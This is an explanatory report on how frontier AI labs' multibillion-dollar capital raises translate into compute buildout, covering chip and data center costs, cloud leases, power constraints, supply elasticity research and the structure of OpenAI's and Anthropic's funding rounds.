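# Large Private Capital Raises and the Frontier AI Compute Buildout: GPU Backlogs, Data Center Leases and Power Contracts

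## How frontier AI compute is bought and paid for

Frontier AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, run on specialized chips that companies install by the hundred thousand in purpose-built data centers. The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier labs, have sold shares to private investors in rounds of tens of billions of dollars, largely to pay for computing power, or compute. Labs need cloud companies, builders, lenders, chip designers, a handful of factories and the electricity grid to turn that money into compute. Whether a large raise gets capacity running sooner depends on what these parties can do with the money.

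### Chips, racks and gigawatts

An accelerator is a chip built to do the many parallel calculations that AI models require. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an explainer by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, launched at $34,000.

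Server makers pack accelerators into racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a typical rack in a data center without AI hardware. Air cannot carry that much heat away, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips. A data center is a group of buildings full of these racks, with chillers or cooling towers, backup generators and a substation outside. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres and had around 3,000 workers in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

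The industry measures AI data centers in gigawatts because their chips, cooling and power supply must be matched in watts. One gigawatt is enough to power around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Gigawatts also track spending fairly well, since AI chips have drawn about the same number of watts per dollar from one generation to the next.

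An announced "gigawatt" may refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power covers the servers and the network equipment that links them. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power for hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon and Google) and 1.4 times for everyone else. A one-gigawatt facility therefore holds between 0.7 and 0.85 gigawatts of computing equipment.

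For the computing itself, analysts use the H100-equivalent, or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Chips are converted to H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing their rated performance by the H100's. A Google TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls this an imperfect proxy because it relies on paper specifications, and real workloads can run faster or slower than those suggest.

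Computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), grows faster than power capacity because newer chips do more computing per gigawatt. OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have published a series for its own power capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts that series from 0.2 gigawatts to about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, and from 1.9 gigawatts to about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. Power capacity grew between nine and ten times over, while computing capacity grew about seventeen times, so computing capacity per gigawatt nearly doubled.

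### Who pays whom

In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga sort the industry into hardware vendors, cloud providers and AI labs, and note that these groups often overlap. Splitting them further makes the money easier to follow.

| Party | What it supplies | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab (OpenAI, Anthropic) | AI models, by subscription or by usage | Businesses and consumers; investors, in a capital raise |
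| Hyperscaler (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle) | Computing capacity, for its own use or for rent | Labs and other cloud customers |
| Neocloud (CoreWeave, Nebius) | Rented accelerators | Labs, and sometimes hyperscalers |
| Site developer (Crusoe, TeraWulf) | A finished building with power | The cloud company that leases it |
| Chip company (Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom) | Accelerators | Whoever will own the chips, often through a server maker such as Dell |
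| Chip manufacturer (TSMC) | Fabrication of the chips | Chip companies |
| Utility | Grid connection and electricity | The developer or the data center's operator |
| Lender | Cash up front | The owner of the chips or building, out of later rent |

A lab's money passes through several other companies before it reaches the few manufacturers at the far end of this chain. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory in those chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need.

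OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest. Small cloud customers pay a published price per GPU-hour, while large ones negotiate contracts that typically commit them to a minimum spend, as Carpinelli and colleagues describe. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta also run frontier labs in-house, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, mostly uses its own data centers. Google also designs chips, owns data centers and rents compute to Anthropic, which competes with Google's own lab.

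### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI currently estimates the capital cost of a data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and network equipment account for $26 billion, and the building, land and utility works account for the other $12 billion. The total is typically $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, because cooling and losses use some of that power.

In November 2025 Epoch AI gave a higher figure, $44 billion, of which $30 billion was for IT hardware. Most of the apparent fall in price since then comes from a change of unit. The older figure was per gigawatt of server power, which leaves out the switches and management machines between servers. Epoch's methodology sets IT power at 1.14 times server power, so $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power is about $43 billion per gigawatt of server power.

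Other breakdowns give a similar split. Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors that about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking and 35% to data centers, as quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The brokerage Bernstein attributes close to a third of the cost to mechanical and electrical systems, including about 6% for generators and turbines and 5% for transformers, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The categories don't match exactly, but an estimate of roughly two-thirds for computing equipment seems safe.

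Epoch AI's cost model describes a typical US site that a hyperscaler owns, with Nvidia GB200 servers and all its power from the grid. A developer who has to install gas turbines would probably pay more. With costs spread over the life of the assets and a return on capital included, Epoch AI estimates an annual cost of $8.5 million per megawatt, or $8.5 billion for a one-gigawatt site. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Day-to-day running costs are only $0.9 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. On the model's inputs, electricity costs around $600 million a year, about a tenth of the yearly cost of the servers it powers. Because power is cheap relative to everything else in the building, an operator with idle chips would gladly pay well over the usual rate to get it sooner.

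### One order from start to finish

Suppose a lab wants one gigawatt of IT capacity that has yet to be built. At 1,000 watts per chip, it would need about 575,000 accelerators in some 8,000 racks, based on Epoch's ratios.

The lab first needs funding, but much less than $38 billion, because it will not own what is built. It needs enough cash and revenue to convince a cloud company that it can pay for years. It then signs a compute contract. If the contract runs for five years and the price only covers the owner's costs, the lab commits to paying more than $42 billion, but it pays monthly, and mostly after the machines are running.

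The cloud company can house the machines in a data center it builds on its own land, or lease from a site developer, who provides the plot, the permits and a large power connection. The signed lease helps the developer borrow, usually through a company set up for that one project and sometimes with a financially stronger firm's promise to cover part of any loss. Securing power is nominally the next step, though a developer may have done so long before any lab was involved. The site needs 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts, including cooling and losses. Some of that can come from generators on the site. The plan at Abilene was to start on gas turbines and connect to the grid to scale up.

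The chip order is the largest single bill, around $26 billion with servers and networking. The chip company has to secure fabrication at TSMC and memory from its suppliers. Accelerators that arrive before the building has power sit in a warehouse while newer ones come to market. Construction at Abilene was to take around two years, and large sites open one building at a time. Before the lab can use any compute, technicians have to install and connect the racks, which took the neocloud CoreWeave about three months in early 2025 and a matter of weeks by the end of that year.

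Anthropic's recent orders follow this outline, but with separate contracts for equipment and space. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Anthropic leases more than a gigawatt of Google TPU systems for five years from an equipment company, and investors have committed $34.5 billion of debt for them. It leases space for the systems from Fluidstack, a cloud company that rents 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity at five sites, where the project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion. The equipment lenders release their money in roughly 16 stages as racks arrive, and Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when it receives it. The order is therefore backed by nearly $50 billion of outside debt, and Anthropic mostly pays as the capacity becomes available.

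### Hyperscalers' cash and labs' raises

Until this year the hyperscalers could pay for their data centers with the cash their businesses generated. In the first nine months of 2026 Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together generated $542.9 billion of operating cash flow and spent $556.9 billion on capital investment, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Spending had not exceeded cash flow since 2011, and a year earlier the five had a surplus of $143.5 billion. Epoch AI had projected that spending would overtake cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026, based on growth of around 70% a year in capital spending and 23% in operating cash flow. In the latest quarter only Microsoft covered its spending from operations, while the others drew on reserves or raised money, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles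 Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, by Fitzgerald's tally of their guidance. Neoclouds plan to spend much less, with CoreWeave at about $38 billion and Nebius at $27 billion, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). Some of the hyperscalers' spending goes to things other than AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter, and even that division does plenty of ordinary computing. Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion, citing delayed "third party capacity deliveries", so a lower spending forecast doesn't necessarily mean a shortage of cash.

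OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue*. That is large but not dominant beside hyperscaler spending, since the four biggest hyperscalers spent as much in under eight weeks of the third quarter. A lab's spending on compute is a fairer measure of its importance. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone. Adding these sums to hyperscaler capital spending would count some of the money twice, because cloud companies use the labs' rent to recover what they spent on chips.

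The labs' share of the world's hardware is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%. The total is probably still under half when the labs inside Google and Meta are included. Much of the uncertainty is about how much compute was operational. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by then, but only 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to go into service, and 12 million if they take two. Epoch AI's later median estimates for the five labs sum to about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of 16 million and just over half of 12 million.

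Those shares are a year old and have very likely risen, since OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled. The rest of the hardware runs recommendation systems at companies like Meta, open-weight models, and work for smaller AI developers and many other cloud customers. A lab with fresh capital competes with all of these users for the same chips and buildings, though its demand is growing unusually fast. A lab can also expand by taking over existing capacity. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100e, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. Colossus 1 was already running, so that part of the deal gave Anthropic more compute without adding to the total supply.

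## What it means for money to speed up a buildout

A capital raise speeds up the buildout if more computing capacity is running on a given date than would have been running without the raise. Let K₁(t) be the capacity running at date t after the raise, and K₀(t) the capacity that would have been running at the same date if the raise had never happened:

acceleration at date t = K₁(t) − K₀(t)

The date matters because the same raise can add nothing by the end of 2026 and a lot by 2029. Capacity counts as running once someone can use it, so a signed contract or an empty building adds nothing to either term. Nobody can observe K₀, the capacity that would be running without the raise, so every claim of acceleration depends on an estimate of it.

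Acceleration can also be measured as time saved. The world's stock of AI compute has been roughly tripling each year, so adding 1% to it puts the buildout only about three days ahead.

### Plans, queues and transfers

A lab that announces a larger target after a raise may not be building any faster. It might increase its target from two gigawatts to five, but if the extra three gigawatts are due in 2031, or never get built, its capacity in 2027 is the same as before.

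New orders can also lengthen a queue without increasing output. Suppose a server maker ships 100 racks a month and has orders for 600. A newly funded customer orders 300 more. The backlog grows from six months to nine, but the server maker still ships 100 racks a month. If the new customer pays to go first, it gets all its racks within three months and everyone else waits three months longer.

Capacity can also pass from one company to another, as it did when Anthropic took over Colossus 1. The buyer who loses out is usually harder to identify. Google and Microsoft were in talks for computing capacity at the neocloud Nscale before the deal went to Anthropic, according to a Semafor headline listed in Byoviral's *Anthropic Seals $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026). If either would have taken the capacity on the same schedule, Anthropic's money changed who will use it without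 increasing the total. That change matters a great deal to Anthropic and may affect which lab leads.

### The input that sets the pace

A data center needs chips, a building and power at the same time. To a first approximation, what it can run is the smallest of the three, with each measured by the gigawatts it can support:

running capacity = min(chips, buildings, power)

A company with chips for 1.2 gigawatts, buildings for 1.0 and power for 0.7 can run only 0.7 gigawatts. Power is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits the buildout, so another $10 billion of chips would not raise the company's running capacity. If it secures 0.6 gigawatts more power, its running capacity rises only to 1.0 gigawatts, because it is then short of buildings.

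Money speeds up a buildout if it buys more of whatever is limiting construction in time. A developer that has a site, a permit and a power connection but no credit could move much faster after a raise. A raise may not help a developer waiting for a transformer, unless the developer can pay to go ahead of someone else or generate its own power. Different companies face different constraints in the same month, so the answer for one lab or site doesn't apply to the whole industry.

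### What 20% more spending buys

When the scarce input is something for sale, such as accelerators, the effect of extra money depends on how far sellers can expand output. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. Suppose supply follows

Q = P^e

where P is the price and Q the quantity, both equal to 1 before the raise, and e is the elasticity. Buyers' total spending, P × Q, then rises by 20%:

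P × P^e = 1.2, so P = 1.2^(1/(1+e)) and Q = 1.2^(e/(1+e))

With an elasticity of 0.25, the price rises about 16% and the quantity about 4%. With an elasticity of 4, the price rises about 4% and the quantity about 16%, so most of the money buys additional chips.

The same model gives how many chips each buyer gets if all the new spending comes from one newly funded lab and everyone else spends as many dollars as before. The quantities below are percentages of the total sold before the raise.

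| Elasticity of supply | Rise in price | Rise in total quantity | New lab's purchases | Loss to other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15.7% | 3.7% | 17.3% | 13.6% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 18.3% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 3.7% | 15.7% | 19.3% | 3.6% |

The lab's own purchases are nearly the same in every row, so the raise works well for the lab whatever the elasticity. But at an elasticity of 0.25, almost four-fifths of its chips would otherwise have gone to other buyers. A lab's rapid growth after a raise is therefore weak evidence that the raise sped up the buildout as a whole.

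A 20% increase in spending is also very large. If OpenAI spent its entire $122 billion round in one year and none of it replaced other spending, it would equal about 17% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend in 2026. The time saved is still modest. When the world's stock of compute triples in a year, the chips added that year make up two-thirds of the total at the end. Adding 3.7% more new chips would put the buildout about eight days ahead of schedule, and adding 15.7% more would put it about a month ahead.

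Real sellers don't follow such a simple curve. A chip company may hold its price and make customers wait. The shortage then appears in delivery times or GPU rental prices, and output rises just as little as if the company had raised its price. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) lists "bottleneck rents", the extra profits from selling something scarce, among the things that support the share prices of the largest AI infrastructure companies. When supply is inelastic, much of the new money ends up as these profits.

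### Why supply responds slowly

Within a year, a chip manufacturer can run its existing lines harder, sell its stock, or switch lines over from other products. These steps add little output when the lines are already busy, or when memory and packaging are also short. Over several years, the manufacturer and its suppliers can build new factories and train people to run them, and competitors can enter. Supply elasticity is therefore low at first and rises over time if manufacturers expect demand to last long enough to pay for a factory.

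Kydland and Prescott (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, included this delay in a model of the US economy. New productive capital in their model takes four quarters to build, with the cost spread evenly. Christiano and Todd (1996), in *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations*, went back to the surveys behind that assumption and found that a good part of the delay comes before construction. In a 1960 survey, large industrial projects took 22 months on average. In the first seven months, companies drew up plans, arranged financing and applied for permits, which cost little compared with building. In another survey, of 25 projects, companies spent less than 5% of the total cost in the first three months after the board's approval.

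A raise might shorten the planning stage somewhat, since arranging finance is one of the planning tasks. It won't do much to speed up permits, and on those averages a company with unlimited cash still needs 15 months for construction. A raise in January can add capacity by December mainly where a project is already planned, and perhaps under construction, and lacks only the money to finish. These averages come from mid-century industrial plants, and a leading-edge chip factory probably takes longer.

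### Evidence from investment tax credits

Economists have used tax incentives to estimate how readily the supply of capital equipment expands. An investment tax credit gives buyers more to spend on machines without changing the capacity of the factories that make them. A capital raise does the same for a single buyer.

Goolsbee (1997), in *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, found that a 10% tax credit raised equipment prices by 3.5% to 7%, and that the increase lasted several years. This means 35% to 70% of the credit went into higher prices. Prices rose most for equipment with large order backlogs or little competition from imports. Wages also rose for the workers who made the equipment. Goolsbee estimated the short-run elasticity of supply at about 1, which matches the middle row of the table.

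Most later work contradicts these findings. Whelan (1999) argued that tax incentives had happened to change at the same time as equipment makers' costs, and found no link between incentives and prices after controlling for those costs. House, Mocanu and Shapiro (2017), in *Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives*, reproduced Goolsbee's result with the original data, but the effect shrank with revised figures and more years. In their 1959–2009 sample, a subsidy of one percentage point raised equipment purchases by about 2% and domestic production by about 1%, with imports making up the difference, and had no robust effect on prices. Hassett and Hubbard (1999), in *Are Investment Incentives Blunted by Changes in Prices of Capital Goods?*, likewise concluded that most countries, even the United States, can buy more capital goods on the world market without raising the price much.

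The critics probably have the stronger argument about equipment in general. House and colleagues had more data, and it showed the prices of investment goods moving far less than the quantities, which is hard to reconcile with inelastic supply. But a large part of their explanation is that a country can import more machines, and this doesn't carry over to accelerators. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, so an American lab that imports more of them may leave fewer for buyers elsewhere. Accelerators also match the kind of equipment for which Goolsbee found the largest price increases.

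None of these economists studied AI chips, so any elasticity for those chips is a guess. A value below 1 within a year and well above 1 over five years seems reasonable. The longer-run response can also outlast the funding that prompted it. In House and colleagues' model, producers who expand during a temporary subsidy keep the extra capacity after it expires.

### Does a shortage of cash hold companies back?

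So far the example has assumed that a raise increases spending. In a perfect capital market it wouldn't, because any company could fund a profitable project regardless of how much cash it had.

Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988), in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, argued that many companies are not in that position. Outsiders can't easily tell good projects from bad ones, so they charge more for their money than a company's own profits cost it. A company in this position should invest more when its own cash flow is strong. To test this, they sorted 422 US manufacturers by how much of their profit they paid out as dividends. A firm that keeps nearly all of its profit, they reasoned, may have no other cheap source of funds. They then estimated, in simplified form,

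I/K = a × Q + g × (CF/K) + error

where I is investment, K is the firm's existing capital and CF is its cash flow. Q compares the firm's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, and stands in for how good its investment opportunities are. The number of interest is g, the extra investment that goes with one more dollar of cash flow. In 1970–75, g was 67 cents for the firms that paid the lowest dividends and 25 cents for those that paid the highest. Over the whole of 1970–84 the figures were 46 and 23 cents. Fazzari and colleagues had expected the gap to narrow as investors got to know the younger firms.

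*Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?* (Kaplan and Zingales, 1997) concluded that they do not. Kaplan and Zingales read the annual reports of the 49 low-dividend firms to see what funds each firm could have used in each year. In 85% of cases, the firm could have invested more that year. Hewlett-Packard, one of the 49, could have done so in every year. Investment was most sensitive to cash flow at the firms that seemed least constrained, the opposite of what the earlier interpretation required.

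They also showed why this could happen in theory. Let a firm have W dollars of its own and raise the rest of its investment, I − W, from outsiders at an extra cost C. Its output from the investment is F(I). The firm invests until the last dollar earns just what it costs, and the response of its investment to one more dollar of its own cash is

dI/dW = C″ / (C″ − F″)

Here C″ is the rate at which outside money gets more expensive as the firm raises more of it, and F″, which is negative, is the rate at which returns diminish. The result is positive, so a firm that pays extra for outside money invests more when it has more cash. But the size of this response depends on the shapes of both curves, and it needn't be larger for the firms in the worst position. With some ordinary production functions, the response grows as the firm gets richer.

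Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen replied in *Investment-cash flow sensitivities are useful* that this model doesn't capture the approach researchers use, and that Kaplan and Zingales had misjudged which firms were constrained and by how much. The second objection is partly right. A company with plenty of cash may be saving it because it doubts it can raise more later, and Kaplan and Zingales acknowledge that such precautionary saving complicates the theory.

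Both sides accept that some companies are short of funds. House and colleagues cite a study of business tax returns by Zwick and Mahon, who argue that financially constrained firms reacted most sharply to a tax break on new equipment. The two sides disagree about whether a correlation between cash and investment can identify these firms. The correlation would be even harder to interpret for an AI lab, because a surge of customers raises both its revenue and its need for compute. The slower method of Kaplan and Zingales seems better suited to labs. It involves finding out what other money was available to the company and what it did not build because it lacked money.

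### Four premises and their objections

The claim that a particular raise accelerated the buildout rests on four premises:

1. The raise relaxed a real limit, so that without it the company would have bought less compute by the date in question.
2. The money went to compute.
3. Supply could respond by that date.
4. Nobody else would have bought the same chips.

The objection to the first premise is that the company had alternatives. A lab that raises $30 billion from one group of investors might have found another group, borrowed the money, or persuaded a cloud company to accept later payment. It also pays for most of its compute as it uses it, so part of a raise may cover bills that are years away. The premise is much more plausible for a lab that spends far more than it earns than for Microsoft or Alphabet. But even such a lab usually has some other source of money, so the raise should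 be compared with the next-best one.

It can also be unclear whether money from a raise went to compute, because it mixes with the company's other cash. A lab may earmark a round for compute that it would have paid for anyway, and spend the revenue this frees up on salaries or acquisitions. Some of the money may pay rent on capacity that is already running, which maintains the lab's supply but adds no new chips.

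Supply may be unable to respond because the binding constraint is something money can't buy by the chosen date. Someone defending the claim can pick a later date, since supply becomes more elastic over time, but this makes the estimate less certain. By 2030, so much else will have changed that K₀ is close to a guess.

The last premise is the easiest to overlook. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to serve a model of a given size grows about 3.4-fold. The demand figure comes from rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes, and Epoch AI calls the comparison highly uncertain. But if it is even roughly right, a chip that one lab passes up won't go unsold for long. The premise is more likely to hold in a slump, when a raise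 might keep an otherwise idle production line running.

A raise that only changes who gets chips in 2026 could still add to supply in 2029, because buyers who miss out give manufacturers a reason to expand. But the raise has to change the manufacturers' plans. This is less likely when they already have a long queue of customers, unless the new customer commits to buying for longer or pays in advance.

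A raise can have a real effect that is much smaller than its headline amount, because each premise may hold only in part and the fractions multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab could have found half of a $30 billion raise elsewhere, and that 70% of the other half goes to compute. That leaves $10.5 billion of additional spending. With an elasticity of 0.25, a fifth of what that money buys is new output, so the raise adds about $2 billion worth of chips. With an elasticity of 4, it adds about $8 billion worth.

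### When the orders come before the money

Large raises and growing backlogs tend to appear in the news together, but the money did not necessarily produce the orders. Often a company wins orders first and then raises money to fill them. Both can also have a common cause, such as a jump in demand for AI that attracts customers and investors at once.

The server maker Supermicro (2026) announced on June 11 that it was selling shares and convertible preferred stock to raise up to $7 billion, mainly to buy components for AI servers. More than 20 customers had ordered about $39 billion of these servers in the preceding weeks. Because the orders came before the raise, the raise cannot explain the backlog. It could still speed up deliveries if Supermicro has to pay for parts before its customers pay for servers. When parts are scarce, though, Supermicro may be buying parts that would otherwise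 have gone to Dell.

The same announcement also contains reasons for caution. Supermicro stated that the orders "do not constitute firm commitments" and that customers could cancel them. The company might also use some of the money to repay debt. The two main share sales were to bring in about $4.9 billion after fees, and the rest depended on the banks' options to buy more shares and on sales later in the year. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in July Supermicro expected quarterly revenue near the bottom of its forecast range of $11 billion to $12.5 billion. This is weak evidence about the money's effect, because the quarter ended about two weeks after the money began to arrive.

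Lambda, a neocloud that Nvidia has invested in, followed the same order. Its backlog grew from $15 billion in June 2026 to $50 billion in September, according to an investor document described by Asianet Newsable, which cites the Wall Street Journal. A single $35 billion contract with Anthropic matches the whole increase. It runs for six years and covers about 350 megawatts at a Texas data center that the developer Hut 8 is building, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic's $35B Lambda Deal*. News of the contract broke at the end of August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026). Lambda then entered talks to raise up to $4 billion at a valuation of $14.5 billion, compared with $5.9 billion the previous November. The contract very likely made the raise possible, or at least much larger. Lambda's $1.5 billion round in November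 also came soon after a big contract, with Microsoft, according to ARY News' *AI data center firm Lambda raises $1.5 Billion*.

But the sequence at one company doesn't settle the question for the whole chain. Lambda had to believe that Anthropic could pay $35 billion over six years, and Anthropic's own fundraising presumably helped persuade it. If so, Anthropic's raise contributed to Lambda's backlog, which then led to another raise. The dates can also mislead, because a company confident of closing a round next month may place its orders this month.

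Whether Anthropic's money will bring the Texas capacity online sooner depends on what Hut 8, Nvidia and Lambda would have done with the site if Anthropic hadn't signed, so dates alone can't show it. Hut 8 was already building the site and Nvidia was to hold the lease, so they would probably have found another customer, though perhaps later or for fewer megawatts.

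## What a funding round gives a lab

Investors in a private round rarely hand over the whole announced sum at once. The sum can include cash paid at closing, later instalments, investments from suppliers that expect orders in return, and credits that the lab can spend only with the investor that issued them. How soon the lab can use the raise to pay for compute depends on this mix.

Anthropic's $65 billion Series H was mostly cash. The company announced the round on May 28, 2026, in a statement published by GIC (2026), the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund. By the end of June, Anthropic held more money than could have come from its other known sources.

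Large companies often invest in instalments. Amazon paid its first $4 billion to Anthropic, in late 2023, in two parts, according to Techzine's *Anthropic raises $3.5 billion with new funding round*. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and promised $20 billion more, tied to performance targets, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A lab can't spend promised money until it arrives, but it may be able to use the promise to secure contracts.

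Tied capital is investment that comes with an agreement to buy from the investor. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply computing capacity that Anthropic expects to cost more than $20 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

Cloud credits are the hardest form of funding to trace. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) describes them as a novelty two years earlier and increasingly common since. Any credits Anthropic received made up less than 7% of the $141.1 billion it had raised by June 30, 2026. The company still held $131.7 billion, and the remaining $9.4 billion includes all the cash it had used since 2021 as well as any credits.

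### The largest raises since 2023

Microsoft was for years OpenAI's main backer, investing roughly $13 billion in exchange for 20% of OpenAI's revenue and the right to resell its models, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon’s $50 Billion OpenAI Investment Could Hinge on AGI*. OpenAI then raised money from a wider group, and The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) lists those rounds. Anthropic had raised $12.4 billion by March 2025, by Techzine's count, less than a fifth of what it later raised in its Series H. Caproasia records Anthropic's November 2025 supplier deal and the amount it was seeking in early 2026. SpaceX's public offering was the only one by then from a company that owned a frontier lab, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts it at $75 billion before the banks' option to buy more shares.

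| Date | Lab | Amount | Investors, terms and stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic | $2 billion | Google, for a 10% stake |
| Late 2023 | Anthropic | $4 billion | Amazon, in two payments |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | Valued OpenAI at $157 billion |
| March 2025 | Anthropic (Series E) | $3.5 billion | Lightspeed, with Cisco, Salesforce and others; valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion |
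| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | Valued OpenAI at $300 billion |
| September 2025 | Anthropic (Series F) | $13 billion | ICONIQ, Fidelity, Lightspeed, Qatar Investment Authority and others; for business demand, safety research and expansion abroad |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Up to $15 billion | Nvidia (up to $10 billion) and Microsoft (up to $5 billion), as part of a partnership |
| By February 2026 | xAI (Series E) | $20 billion | For very large GPU clusters |
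| February 2026 | Anthropic (Series G) | $25 billion sought in January | At a valuation of $350 billion |
| February–March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and others; partly in instalments; for compute, distribution and capital |
| May 2026 | Anthropic (Series H) | $65 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led; for safety research, compute and products |
| June 2026 | SpaceX, including xAI | $75 billion | Public offering |
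| November 2026 | Anthropic | About $81 billion | Public offering |

The stated purposes are vaguer than news coverage of these raises tends to imply. Anthropic's reasons for the Series F, as reported in cash.ch's *Bewertung von KI-Firma Anthropic bei 183 Milliarden Dollar*, did not mention compute by name, although serving more business customers requires it. For the Series H, Anthropic listed compute between safety research and products. None of these statements breaks down the money by purpose.

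Anthropic's November offering was different because stock market investors don't ask for chip orders. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that Anthropic argued the offering could give it more freedom in choosing equipment and sources of funding. Anthropic still sought money from suppliers. On November 10 it planned to sell up to $64.4 billion of shares to the public and another $26 billion privately to business partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The public sale was larger than planned, at 980 million shares for $83 each, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), shows that existing shareholders were also selling and that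 the company gets nothing from their sales. The sale's total of roughly $81 billion is therefore an upper limit on what the base offering gave Anthropic to spend.

### OpenAI's $122 billion, taken apart

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in funding on February 27, 2026, with more investors expected to join. When the round closed on March 31, OpenAI (2026) reported $122 billion of "committed capital". The valuation before the new money was $730 billion in both cases. The first $110 billion brought it to $840 billion (Advisor Perspectives, *OpenAI Finalizes $110 Billion Funding at $730 Billion Value*, 2026), and the last $12 billion brought it to $852 billion.

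| Investor | Amount | Timing | Business attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second, $21.3 billion between June 30 and July 31 | $100 billion more spending on Amazon's cloud over eight years; 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Three instalments planned during 2026 | 3 gigawatts of capacity for running models and 2 gigawatts for training |
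| SoftBank | $30 billion | Three instalments planned during 2026 | None announced with the round |
| Others | $12 billion | Joined by March 31 | None announced with the round |

Suppliers account for $80 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round, or about two-thirds. Another $12 billion came from a long list of funds, Microsoft, and individuals who put in more than $3 billion through their banks, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round*. SoftBank doesn't sell OpenAI chips or cloud services, but it is more than a financial investor because it is due to share the costs of OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate plan.

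The Information reported the plan for three instalments while the parties were still negotiating, according to Republic World's *Amazon's $50 Billion OpenAI Investment May Depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). If the instalments were equal, and Nvidia and SoftBank paid their first ones at closing, OpenAI received $10 billion from each of them, $15 billion from Amazon and perhaps all $12 billion from the others. That is about $47 billion, or 39% of the round's headline amount, and happens to be close to the $50 billion that OpenAI committed to compute for 2026.

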